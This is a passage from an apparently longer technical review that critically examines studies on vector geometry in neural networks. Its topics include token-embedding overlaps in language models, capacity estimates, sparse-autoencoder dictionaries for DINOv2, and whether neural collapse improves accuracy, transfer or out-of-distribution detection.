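The argument assumes that the last-layer vector is perfect and that the lengths of the classifier vectors do not depend on d. Liu, Liu and Gore found the second assumption to be roughly true. However, wider models are also deeper in practice, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the loss comes from processing in the layers. An exponent near 1 fits the idea that interference limits language models, but random vectors would give the same exponent, so it isn't evidence of an optimal arrangement.

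### Input vectors of 45 language models

*Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) compares the input embedding matrices of 45 open models with up to 16,384 dimensions. For each model, Guha calculated the cosines between all pairs of token vectors and set a threshold at their mean plus two standard deviations. This threshold is meant to separate incidental overlaps from meaningful ones. The pairs above it form a long tail of related tokens, including spelling variants such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats".

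The overlap measure was below 0.1 in 31 models and above 0.2 in the other 14. The high-overlap models tend to be narrower, and their mean cosine is typically between 0.1 and 0.9. Nearly all of them have tied matrices, meaning they use the same matrix for input and output. Guha concludes that their token vectors lack the nearly perpendicular arrangement expected from superposition, but notes that tying doesn't fully explain the split between the two groups.

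A shift shared by all the vectors could also explain much of it, because the measure uses uncentered vectors. If every unit vector has 30% of its squared length along one shared direction, the mean cosine is about 0.3, even if the remaining parts are perpendicular. AdamW, a common optimizer for language models, can produce such a shift in classifier vectors, and in a tied matrix these are also the token vectors. Subtracting the mean vector and measuring again would show whether the two groups really differ in their arrangement.

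Among the low-overlap models, wider ones tend to have smaller overlaps. Guha suggests, among other possible explanations, that larger models may sacrifice capacity for more reliable storage. But the overlap measure also falls with width for random vectors, where it equals 2/√d.

| Model | Dimensions d | Overlap measure | Random vectors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 896 | 0.360 | 0.067 | 5.4 |
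| TinyLlama 1.1B | 2,048 | 0.063 | 0.044 | 1.4 |
| Phi 2 | 2,560 | 0.055 | 0.040 | 1.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 0.065 | 0.031 | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 7,168 | 0.059 | 0.024 | 2.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8,192 | 0.100 | 0.022 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 0.048 | 0.016 | 3.1 |

Among the low-overlap models, the wider ones have smaller overlaps because extra dimensions leave more room for the vectors, but their overlaps are larger relative to those of random vectors. This ratio is between 1.4 and 1.7 for the four models with at most 2,560 dimensions, and between 2.0 and 4.5 for the seven with more than 7,000. The vectors in the wide models are therefore spread less evenly than random vectors would be.

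Guha's figures also give a lower limit on the root-mean-square cosine. For a mean μ and standard deviation σ, the root-mean-square is √(μ² + σ²), which is at least (μ + 2σ)/√5. By this limit, the root-mean-square cosine in all 45 models is at least 24% higher than for random vectors. If the token vectors started in uniformly random directions, training moved them away from the Welch bound. Related tokens and common shifts probably both contribute to the higher cosines.

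The same limit shows that the 1/d trend is weak evidence of a near-optimal arrangement. The three smallest Qwen 2.5 models have tied input and output matrices, so Guha's figures for them also describe the output vectors that Liu, Liu and Gore studied. The mean squared cosines are at least 23, 21 and 18 times 1/d for the models with 896, 1,536 and 2,048 dimensions, respectively. These lower limits fall almost in proportion to 1/d but are all about 20 times the squared Welch bound.

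### The corrected capacity formula

Guha used the overlap measure to estimate a model's representational capacity, the number of nearly perpendicular directions it has room for. The estimate is based on the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, a result about random projections, which implies that exp(dε²/C) unit vectors in d dimensions can have pairwise absolute cosines of at most ε, where C is a constant. For Llama 2 7B, with 4,096 dimensions and an overlap measure ε of 0.0645, the best proven constant of 8 gives about 8 vectors. A constant of 3.03, which Guha fitted to simulated random vectors, gives 277. The model's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so Guha inferred that training packs vectors much more tightly than chance would.

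This is the weakest step in the study. In the formula, ε is the largest absolute cosine of any pair, but the study uses the mean plus two standard deviations, which about 2% of pairs exceed in a normal distribution. Random vectors fail the same test as Llama 2. Their overlap measure is 2/√d, so dε² is always 4, and the formula with the fitted constant allows only exp(4/3.03) vectors, fewer than four, however many there are. The mismatch between 277 and 32,000 therefore isn't evidence of tight packing.

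To find a better formula, Guha ran a numerical search for well-separated vectors. It covered sets of 2,000 to 32,000 vectors in 32 to 4,096 dimensions and recorded the largest absolute cosine in each. Replacing ln n with ln(n/d) described the results much better:

ε = √(1.293 · ln(n/d) / d).

The average error fell from 975% to 7.9%, with one fitted constant in both cases. At the lower end, where n = d, the new formula gives an overlap of zero, which makes sense because d vectors can all be perpendicular to each other.

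But the formula describes what one search found in 5,000 steps, and better arrangements exist. For 32,000 vectors in 768 dimensions, it predicts a coherence of 0.079, whereas the frame that Fel and colleagues computed reached 0.0659. For a coherence of 1/64 in 4,096 dimensions, it predicts a capacity of about 9,000 vectors, but the unbiased bases from the second section contain 8.4 million vectors with exactly that coherence. The estimated capacity is therefore not an upper limit, although Guha defines it as one.

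The estimates also extrapolate far beyond the data. Guha tested sets of at most 32,000 vectors, on which the simpler formula and a version with three more fitted constants have similar errors. For Llama 2 7B, however, the simpler formula gives a capacity of 2.2 billion directions and the other gives 40 million. Guha warns that the absolute numbers are unreliable and recommends using them only to compare models. Even these comparisons are sensitive to small changes in the overlap measure. In 8,192 dimensions, raising it from 0.05 to 0.09 multiplies the estimate by more than 800,000.

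Token vectors also may not be a reliable guide to features. In models with separate input and output matrices, Guha found that a token's two vectors are nearly perpendicular, and that the matrices have noticeably different distributions of cosines. Since the overlaps between token vectors differ between the two matrices, the overlaps between features in the layers between them may differ too.

### A dictionary of 32,000 directions for a vision model

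Fel and colleagues looked for features inside DINOv2, a vision model trained on unlabeled images. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a dictionary. The dictionary has 32,000 directions in 768 dimensions. The autoencoder used about eight directions per image patch, always with positive weights, and accounted for more than 88% of the variance in the activations.

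The researchers compared the dictionary with random vectors and with a numerical approximation of a Grassmannian frame. Most pairs of dictionary directions overlapped weakly, but strong overlaps were more common than among random vectors, which indicates clusters. The dictionary's singular values fell more steeply than those of either comparison set, so its directions are concentrated in fewer dimensions. A few pairs were nearly opposite, and some of these represented opposed patterns, such as white and black shirts or vertical and horizontal lines.

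Fel and colleagues report that the dictionary started at random and became more coherent during training, which moved it away from the ideal frame. The random vectors in their comparison are a questionable stand-in for that starting point, because the method requires each direction to lie in the convex hull of real activations, approximated with weighted averages of 128,000 cluster centers.

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana et al., 2025) introduced this restriction because ordinary sparse autoencoders can produce very different dictionaries from the same data. For ordinary autoencoders trained on DINOv2 activations with different random seeds, the best-matching directions from two runs had an average cosine of only about 0.5. Dictionaries confined to the convex hull matched much more closely across runs.

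Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, attribute this agreement to the starting point, because every run of the method's scalable implementation begins with the same cluster centers as its dictionary. They tested this on Pythia-160m, a small language model, by measuring the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) from each direction to its nearest counterpart in another run. When restricted dictionaries started from the same centers, the distance stayed at about zero. When they started at random, it was about 0.35 after 50 million tokens, compared with about 0.17 for ordinary dictionaries. Agreement between runs with the same starting point therefore wouldn't show that the clusters in the DINOv2 dictionary come from the model.

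### Possible causes of the clusters and opposite pairs

Restricting a dictionary to the convex hull could make it coherent from the start. Brzozowski and Chung found that the cluster centers of DINOv2 activations have an average cosine of 0.298, which falls to -0.001 after centering. Weighted averages of the uncentered centers would have a similar shared component. If the 32,000 directions started at such centers, they overlapped more than random vectors before training, and the published comparison cannot show whether training increased or reduced their overlap. However, a shared component probably isn't the whole explanation, because it would raise nearly all the cosines, and most pairs in the dictionary overlap only weakly.

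Uneven variance in the activations is another possible cause, as Fel and colleagues suggest. To rebuild such activations, an autoencoder could crowd its directions into a few dimensions even if the activations were random points with no distinct features. This would explain the steep fall in the singular values and some of the high cosines. The random vectors and the frame both spread evenly over all 768 dimensions, so comparing against them cannot rule this out. Ruling it out would require a comparison with random vectors that have the same covariance as the activations.

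The best evidence for real structure comes from how different tasks use the dictionary. Fel and colleagues trained linear classifiers on DINOv2's activations for recognizing objects, outlining them and estimating depth. For each task, the 100 most important directions were more similar to each other than randomly chosen ones. The 50 most important directions for outlining objects all responded to edges and boundaries and formed a tight group.

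Some of this similarity comes from how the directions were selected. A direction counts as important if it is often strongly active and has a large inner product with the classifier's weights, so the selected directions share a component. But in a random dictionary of the same size, the 100 directions closest to a given vector would have an average cosine of only about 0.01. Selection would have a larger effect in a dictionary that already concentrates in a few dimensions, so the same test on covariance-matched random vectors would be useful here too.

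Co-occurrence explains little of the geometry of the DINOv2 dictionary, although correlated features often had similar directions in the toy models. The correlation between how often two dictionary directions were active together and how much they overlapped was 0.28, which accounts for 8% of the variation. Fel and colleagues point out that reconstructing the activations would probably produce some positive correlation anyway. The low correlation doesn't rule out an effect of co-occurrence in DINOv2 itself, because an autoencoder limited to eight directions per patch has little reason to use two similar ones at once.

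The opposite pairs are harder to explain by the convex hull. If every activation had a positive inner product with some fixed vector, so would every weighted average of activations, and no two directions could be exactly opposite. A strong shared component therefore makes opposite pairs less likely. They are still useful because the autoencoder allows only positive weights. A method that allowed negative weights could represent a quantity that varies in both directions from zero, such as brightness, with a single direction, but the autoencoder must use one direction for light and an opposite one for dark.

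The pairs may thus reflect real axes in DINOv2 that the method splits in two. As in the ReLU models, a pair also needn't be a packing failure if its two features never occur in the same patch.

Fel and colleagues propose a more radical explanation, in which features are points and regions instead of directions. Each attention head in a transformer outputs a weighted average of a set of vectors, and the layer adds up the outputs of all its heads. Activations would then be sums of points from several convex regions, and no frame of directions would be the right benchmark. Their evidence, which they describe as preliminary, includes a test in which weighted averages of ten reference points reconstructed an image's patches with less error than the dictionary did. But the ten points were specific to each image, while the dictionary had to work for all the images.

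In another test, paths that moved between neighboring patches stayed close to real activations, while straight lines between distant patches did not. This is also weak evidence, because a path made of short steps between data points stays close to the data by construction.

Training more dictionaries would help separate the possible causes:

- **An ordinary sparse autoencoder on the same centered activations.** If the clusters disappear, the convex hull probably caused them.
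- **The same method on artificial activations.** These would come from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of the real ones. Clusters that also appear here do not require any features in the model beyond uneven variance.
- **The same method on an untrained DINOv2.** Clusters that also appear here are not something the model learned.
- **Signed weights.** If opposite pairs merge into single directions when the autoencoder can use negative weights, they were two halves of one axis.

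Researchers should record the cosines for each dictionary both before and after training. Otherwise they can't tell whether training moved the directions toward the ideal frame or away from it.

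## Whether a smaller deviation means a better model

The geometric optimum minimizes the sum of a training loss and a penalty on the weights. Neither term measures accuracy on new images, so a network closer to a simplex could still be less useful than one farther from it. In published experiments, networks closer to a simplex are usually slightly more accurate on the original task and often detect unfamiliar inputs better, but they sometimes perform worse on new tasks.

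### Gains late in training

*Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* made the original case that collapse is beneficial. Papyan, Han and Donoho compared each network's test accuracy when the network first reached zero training error with its accuracy at the end of training. Accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 combinations of dataset and network and fell in three, two of them on ImageNet. The median change was a gain of 0.35 percentage points, and the changes ranged from a gain of 3.0 points for a DenseNet on STL-10, a small photograph dataset, to a loss of 2.7 points for a DenseNet on ImageNet.

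"Prevalence of Neural Collapse During the Terminal Phase of Deep Learning Training" tested robustness with DeepFool, a method that searches for the smallest change to an image that alters the network's answer. The required change usually grew over the terminal phase. The mean improvement in the robustness measure was 0.245 and the median only 0.025, so a few networks account for most of the average.

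These results don't show that collapse caused the gains. The loss, the vector lengths and the learning rate also change late in training, and cutting the learning rate can raise test accuracy by itself. The comparison also favors the final epoch, because for each network the researchers tried 10 or 25 learning rates and kept the one with the lowest test error at the end.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Demystifying the Generalization Behaviors When Neural Collapse Emerges*, offer an explanation based on margins, the differences between the correct class's score and the other classes' scores. An example whose smallest margin is p adds at least log(1 + e^(-p)) to the loss, so every margin must be at least 4.6 if the losses of all training examples add up to 0.01, and at least 6.9 if they add up to 0.001. Gao and colleagues prove an upper limit on test error that contains, for each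 pair of classes, a term inversely proportional to the pair's margin.

Doubling all the classifier vectors doubles every margin without changing any prediction. It also doubles the range of scores that the proof must cover, which cancels the benefit of the larger margins. The limit becomes stricter only if margins grow relative to the lengths of the vectors, and a falling loss doesn't guarantee that.

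Gao and colleagues also measured the margins between all pairs of CIFAR-10 classes in three network designs, at the terminal-phase epoch with the best test accuracy. In a fully collapsed network all these margins would be equal, but the measured margins still varied widely. These networks therefore reached their best accuracy without near-perfect symmetry, though the measurement doesn't show whether more even margins would have improved it.

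### Building the optimum into the network

If closeness to the simplex is itself beneficial, imposing it should help. Koromilas and colleagues trace this idea to hyperspherical prototype networks in 2019, which used well-separated class vectors chosen before training. In 2022, Yang and colleagues fixed the classifier as a simplex and trained only the layers before it. Later methods used other fixed sets of equiangular vectors or steered a trainable classifier toward the nearest simplex.

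Koromilas and colleagues instead let the class vectors move, but only on the unit sphere. NormFace, an existing method of this kind, applies cross-entropy to features and classifier vectors of length 1, comparing each example with all n class vectors. Their first new loss, NTCE, reverses this by comparing each example's class vector with all the examples in the batch, which usually gives many more comparisons. But it also pushes other examples of the same class away from their own class vector. Their second loss, NONL, avoids this by leaving those examples out of the comparison.

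The table compares these losses with ordinary cross-entropy and with a fixed simplex. The transfer score is the average result on eight other image datasets, for which the researchers froze the network and trained only a new final layer or detection head. The corruption error is the network's error on images with 15 kinds of damage, such as blur and noise, relative to a reference network's error.

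| | Cross-entropy | Fixed simplex | NormFace | NTCE | NONL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank of class means, CIFAR-100 (ideal 99) | 57.1 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Accuracy on CIFAR-100, % | 72.1 | 72.1 | 72.4 | 72.9 | 73.6 |
| Accuracy on ImageNet, % | 75.4 | 75.4 | 76.4 | 76.7 | 76.5 |
| Transfer score | 67.0 | 54.6 | 68.7 | 68.3 | 70.7 |
| Corruption error (lower is better) | 80.1 | 79.2 | 77.8 | 77.6 | 77.8 |

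The fixed simplex raised the effective rank from 57 to 95 without improving accuracy on either dataset, and its transfer score was 12 points lower than cross-entropy's. NONL was also close to the simplex on CIFAR-100 but had the best transfer score, so closeness to the simplex cannot explain the difference. The fixed-simplex method also uses a different loss, which only pulls each feature toward its own class vector, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the loss from that of the fixed vectors.

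NormFace achieved most of the gain on ImageNet and in robustness without the new losses, so fixing the lengths may matter more than the last few percent of symmetry. About 40% of NONL's advantage over cross-entropy in transfer comes from a single dataset of car models.

Koromilas and colleagues report that their losses matched cross-entropy's final values on four of five collapse metrics in under 7.5% of the training iterations. This shows faster progress toward a certain geometry, not a certain accuracy. They saved time more clearly in supervised contrastive learning, which trains a network to place images of the same class together and normally needs a separate phase to train a classifier. Using the class means as the classifier replaced that phase with a single pass through the data. Accuracy was the same on three datasets and two points higher on the fourth. Both new losses work less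 well with small batches, which contain too few examples for comparison.

Gao and colleagues tested whether the orientation of a fixed simplex matters. They trained each network ten times with the same random seed, changing only the rotation of the simplex or the assignment of its corners to classes. All the networks fitted the training data, but their test accuracies differed noticeably. Gao and colleagues conclude that some orientations suit the data better than others.

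Ordinary variation between random starts could explain the same result when there are enough dimensions for a simplex. A linear layer produced the features in these networks. If no activation function follows that layer, rotating the classifier has exactly the same effect on training as rotating the layer's starting weights in the opposite direction. The same is true of swapping two corners of the simplex, because the swap is a reflection. A fair control would keep the simplex fixed and change only that layer's starting weights.

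Which class goes in which position matters when there are too few dimensions for a simplex, as in the runs with ten classes in six dimensions. For example, Jiang and colleagues' two-dimensional network was about two percentage points less accurate when cats were placed opposite dogs.

### Collapse on training images and on new images

Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, argue that collapse is mainly an optimization phenomenon. They separate collapse on the training images from two kinds of collapse on new images. In strong test collapse, every new image lands on the point for its class, while in weak test collapse it lands on one of n points, possibly the wrong one.

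Strong test collapse is unrealistic because its definition requires it to occur for a training set of any size. A network trained on ten images would have to classify new images as well as the best possible classifier. Weak test collapse is possible, since extra layers could convert a network's answer into one of n fixed vectors without improving the answers. Collapse on the training images is neither sufficient nor necessary for good predictions. A network can fit those images and give random answers to all others, and networks that see each example at most once can generalize well without collapsing.

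Hui and colleagues trained several network designs on five image datasets for 80,000 steps, well past zero training error, and measured the plain ratio of within-class to between-class variance. This ratio usually became very small on training images. On test images it stayed well above zero in every setting, even when they measured weak collapse by grouping the test features into n clusters.

Some of the spread on test images comes from misclassified images. Even if every test image landed exactly on a corner of a ten-class simplex, an error rate of 5% would keep the ratio at about 0.12, as in the earlier example with image corruptions. A lower ratio on test images therefore partly reflects a lower error rate, as Hui and colleagues acknowledge.

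They also varied the number of CIFAR-10 training images from 12,500 to 50,000. With more images, the features of test images clustered more tightly and those of training images less tightly, so stronger training collapse went with worse generalization. The size of the training set drove both changes, because networks trained on more images generalize better and take longer to collapse. The experiment shows that one can't rank networks trained on different amounts of data by their training collapse, but not that collapsing further would harm any one of them.

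Li and colleagues cite other studies that found collapse on new images from the same source, though less of it in finite samples. This disagreement is partly about definitions. Hui and colleagues count a result as collapse only if the spread vanishes for a fixed number of training examples, whereas other researchers also count a substantial reduction.

### Transfer to new classes

Hui and colleagues' strongest argument concerns reusing features for a finer task. Suppose a network learns to sort ten kinds of image into two groups of five, animals and objects, and maps every image to one of two points, one for each group. A classifier that uses these features to tell the ten kinds apart can't exceed 20% accuracy, because the five kinds in each group have identical features.

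In a milder version of this, they trained a ResNet18 to separate four kinds of animal from four kinds of object, using 20,000 CIFAR-10 images. They saved checkpoints during training, then retrained the whole network from each one to recognize all eight kinds, using 10,000 other images. Checkpoints with stronger collapse led to lower accuracy after retraining. A small network trained first to separate odd from even digits and then to recognize all ten showed the same pattern.

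The digit result is weak evidence. The final test used only 100 images, so the standard error at 90% accuracy is three points, and the researchers reported the best test result over a range of learning rates. The CIFAR-10 test used 2,000 images, which reduces the standard error to about 0.7 points. In both experiments, later checkpoints had also trained longer on the coarse task, so the earlier layers may have become more specialized regardless of the final geometry.

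A small spread within classes doesn't have to destroy finer distinctions. Suppose two breeds of dog share a label, their mean features are 2 apart, and each breed's features vary around its mean with a standard deviation of 0.5. A threshold halfway between the means misclassifies 2.3% of the dogs. If training shrinks both the distance between the means and the standard deviation a hundredfold, the error is still 2.3%. If it shrinks the distance a hundredfold but the standard deviation only tenfold, the error rises to 42%. The usual collapse measures don't use the breed labels, so they can't distinguish these cases.

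Li and colleagues found a more reliable predictor by measuring collapse on the new task's training data. They trained ResNet50 networks on CIFAR-100 with different image alterations, then froze them. The more tightly the features clustered by class on CIFAR-10, the better a new linear classifier performed on CIFAR-10 and three other datasets. The relationship also held across public ImageNet models and across the layers of a single network. This is consistent with Hui and colleagues' findings, because features that cluster by the new labels have kept the distinctions the new task needs.

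Collapse on the original training data was a poor predictor of transfer performance. In one set of Li and colleagues' experiments, transfer improved as the spread within the original classes rose to about 1, then stopped improving. In another set, transfer was still improving when the spread was above 2. A large spread can mean that the features are rich, but an untrained network also has a large spread, and its features barely separate the classes.

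Tighter clustering on a new task doesn't always mean a better model. When Li and colleagues retrained a whole ResNet on photographs of pets, the spread of its clusters fell to 0.12 and its accuracy was 86.3%. Retraining a single block, with a shortcut from that block to the classifier, left a spread of 0.39 but gave 92.1% accuracy. The fully retrained network had probably overfitted, so its tight clusters on the training photographs didn't carry over to new ones.

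### Detection of unfamiliar inputs

A classifier of animals should ideally recognize that a photograph of a bridge belongs to none of its classes. Tight clusters could make such an image easier to notice, but only if its features fall between the clusters rather than collapsing onto one. If the bridge landed exactly on the "dog" corner, no method that used only those features could detect that it was unfamiliar.

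*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) measured detection and transfer at different layers of a VGG17 trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Across layers and four unfamiliar datasets, stronger collapse went with better detection (a correlation of 0.77) and worse transfer (-0.60). All the layers belong to one network, and later layers differ from earlier ones in other ways too, so the correlations don't isolate the effect of collapse.

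The proposed method uses features from earlier layers for transfer and the output of the full network for detection. A penalty keeps the earlier features apart by raising the loss when features in a batch lie very close to their nearest neighbors. A fixed simplex after those layers encourages collapse near the output.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 detection methods to find which suits a given network. They described each network by eight collapse measures taken on its training data. The methods tended to rank similarly on networks with similar collapse measures, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.70 depending on the type of training. After accounting for accuracy on familiar images, the correlations were 0.32 to 0.59. In three of the four types of training, the best single predictor was how far the angles between classifier vectors were from those of a simplex.

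They then fitted a model on VGG-13 networks to predict a shortlist of suitable methods from the collapse measures alone, and tested it on ResNet-18 networks. Compared with always using the single best method, the shortlists reduced the extra detection error by 55% to 80%. This comparison favors the shortlists, because it sets the best of about eight methods on each one against a single method. Compared with random shortlists of the same length, which is a fairer test, the reduction was about 36% for unfamiliar images similar or moderately similar to the training data, and 65% for very different ones.

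On ImageNet models and fine-tuned vision transformers, random shortlists did about as well as predicted ones. The measures help choose a detection method for closely related convolutional networks, but they don't establish that a more collapsed network detects unfamiliar images better.

### Ranking architectures by their lowest coherence

An earlier paper, *Reframing Neural Networks* (Murdock, Cazenavette and Lucey, 2021), uses frame theory to compare network designs before training. It combines the weights of all layers into one large matrix and treats the columns as a set of vectors. The connections between layers determine which entries must be zero, and these zeros limit how far apart the columns can be. For each design, the method searches without training data for the weights with the lowest average squared cosine between columns, which gives a lower bound on coherence.

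Designs with a lower minimum tended to have lower error on new images from MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Larger networks usually have both a lower minimum and a lower error, so size could explain much of this, and comparing networks with equal numbers of weights is more informative. Adding shortcut connections between layers reduced both the minimum and the error, and the difference was larger in deeper networks. However, these connections also make deep networks easier to train, which could explain the lower error even if coherence plays no role.

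This minimum is what a design could achieve, and training may not find weights that reach it. Murdock and colleagues point out that trained networks often generalize well despite fairly high coherence, so the result gives no reason to prefer the less coherent of two trained networks with the same design. The method also doesn't apply directly to transformers, in which the connections between tokens vary in strength with the input.

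### When to measure closeness and when to enforce it

Deviation from the optimum is most useful for diagnosing training. A change in deviation between checkpoints of one network, or between runs that differ in a single setting, can reveal unfinished training or an effect of the optimizer that training accuracy doesn't show. Accuracy on held-out images is a better basis for choosing between finished networks because it measures the goal directly. For transfer, the spread of the new task's classes is a more useful guide than the spread of the original classes.

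Enforcing the optimum makes most sense if the list of classes will not change, the classes are balanced or the method corrects for imbalance, and all mistakes are equally serious. Even then, the expected gain in accuracy is around one point. On current evidence, trainable class vectors of length 1 are a better default than a fixed simplex, which did not improve accuracy on ImageNet or CIFAR-100 and transferred much worse. Detection of unfamiliar inputs can be another reason to enforce the optimum, but it needs a separate test on images from outside the training classes.

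Enforcing a simplex is risky if the similarities between classes will matter later. All classes in a simplex are equally far apart, so the class means no longer show which classes are related. That information is useful for finding similar images, for later dividing classes into subclasses, and for systems in which confusing two breeds of dog is less serious than confusing a dog with a car. Networks often group classes by meaning early in training, so an earlier checkpoint may work better for these purposes than the final one. An earlier layer can also retain the similarities while the last layer approaches the simplex.
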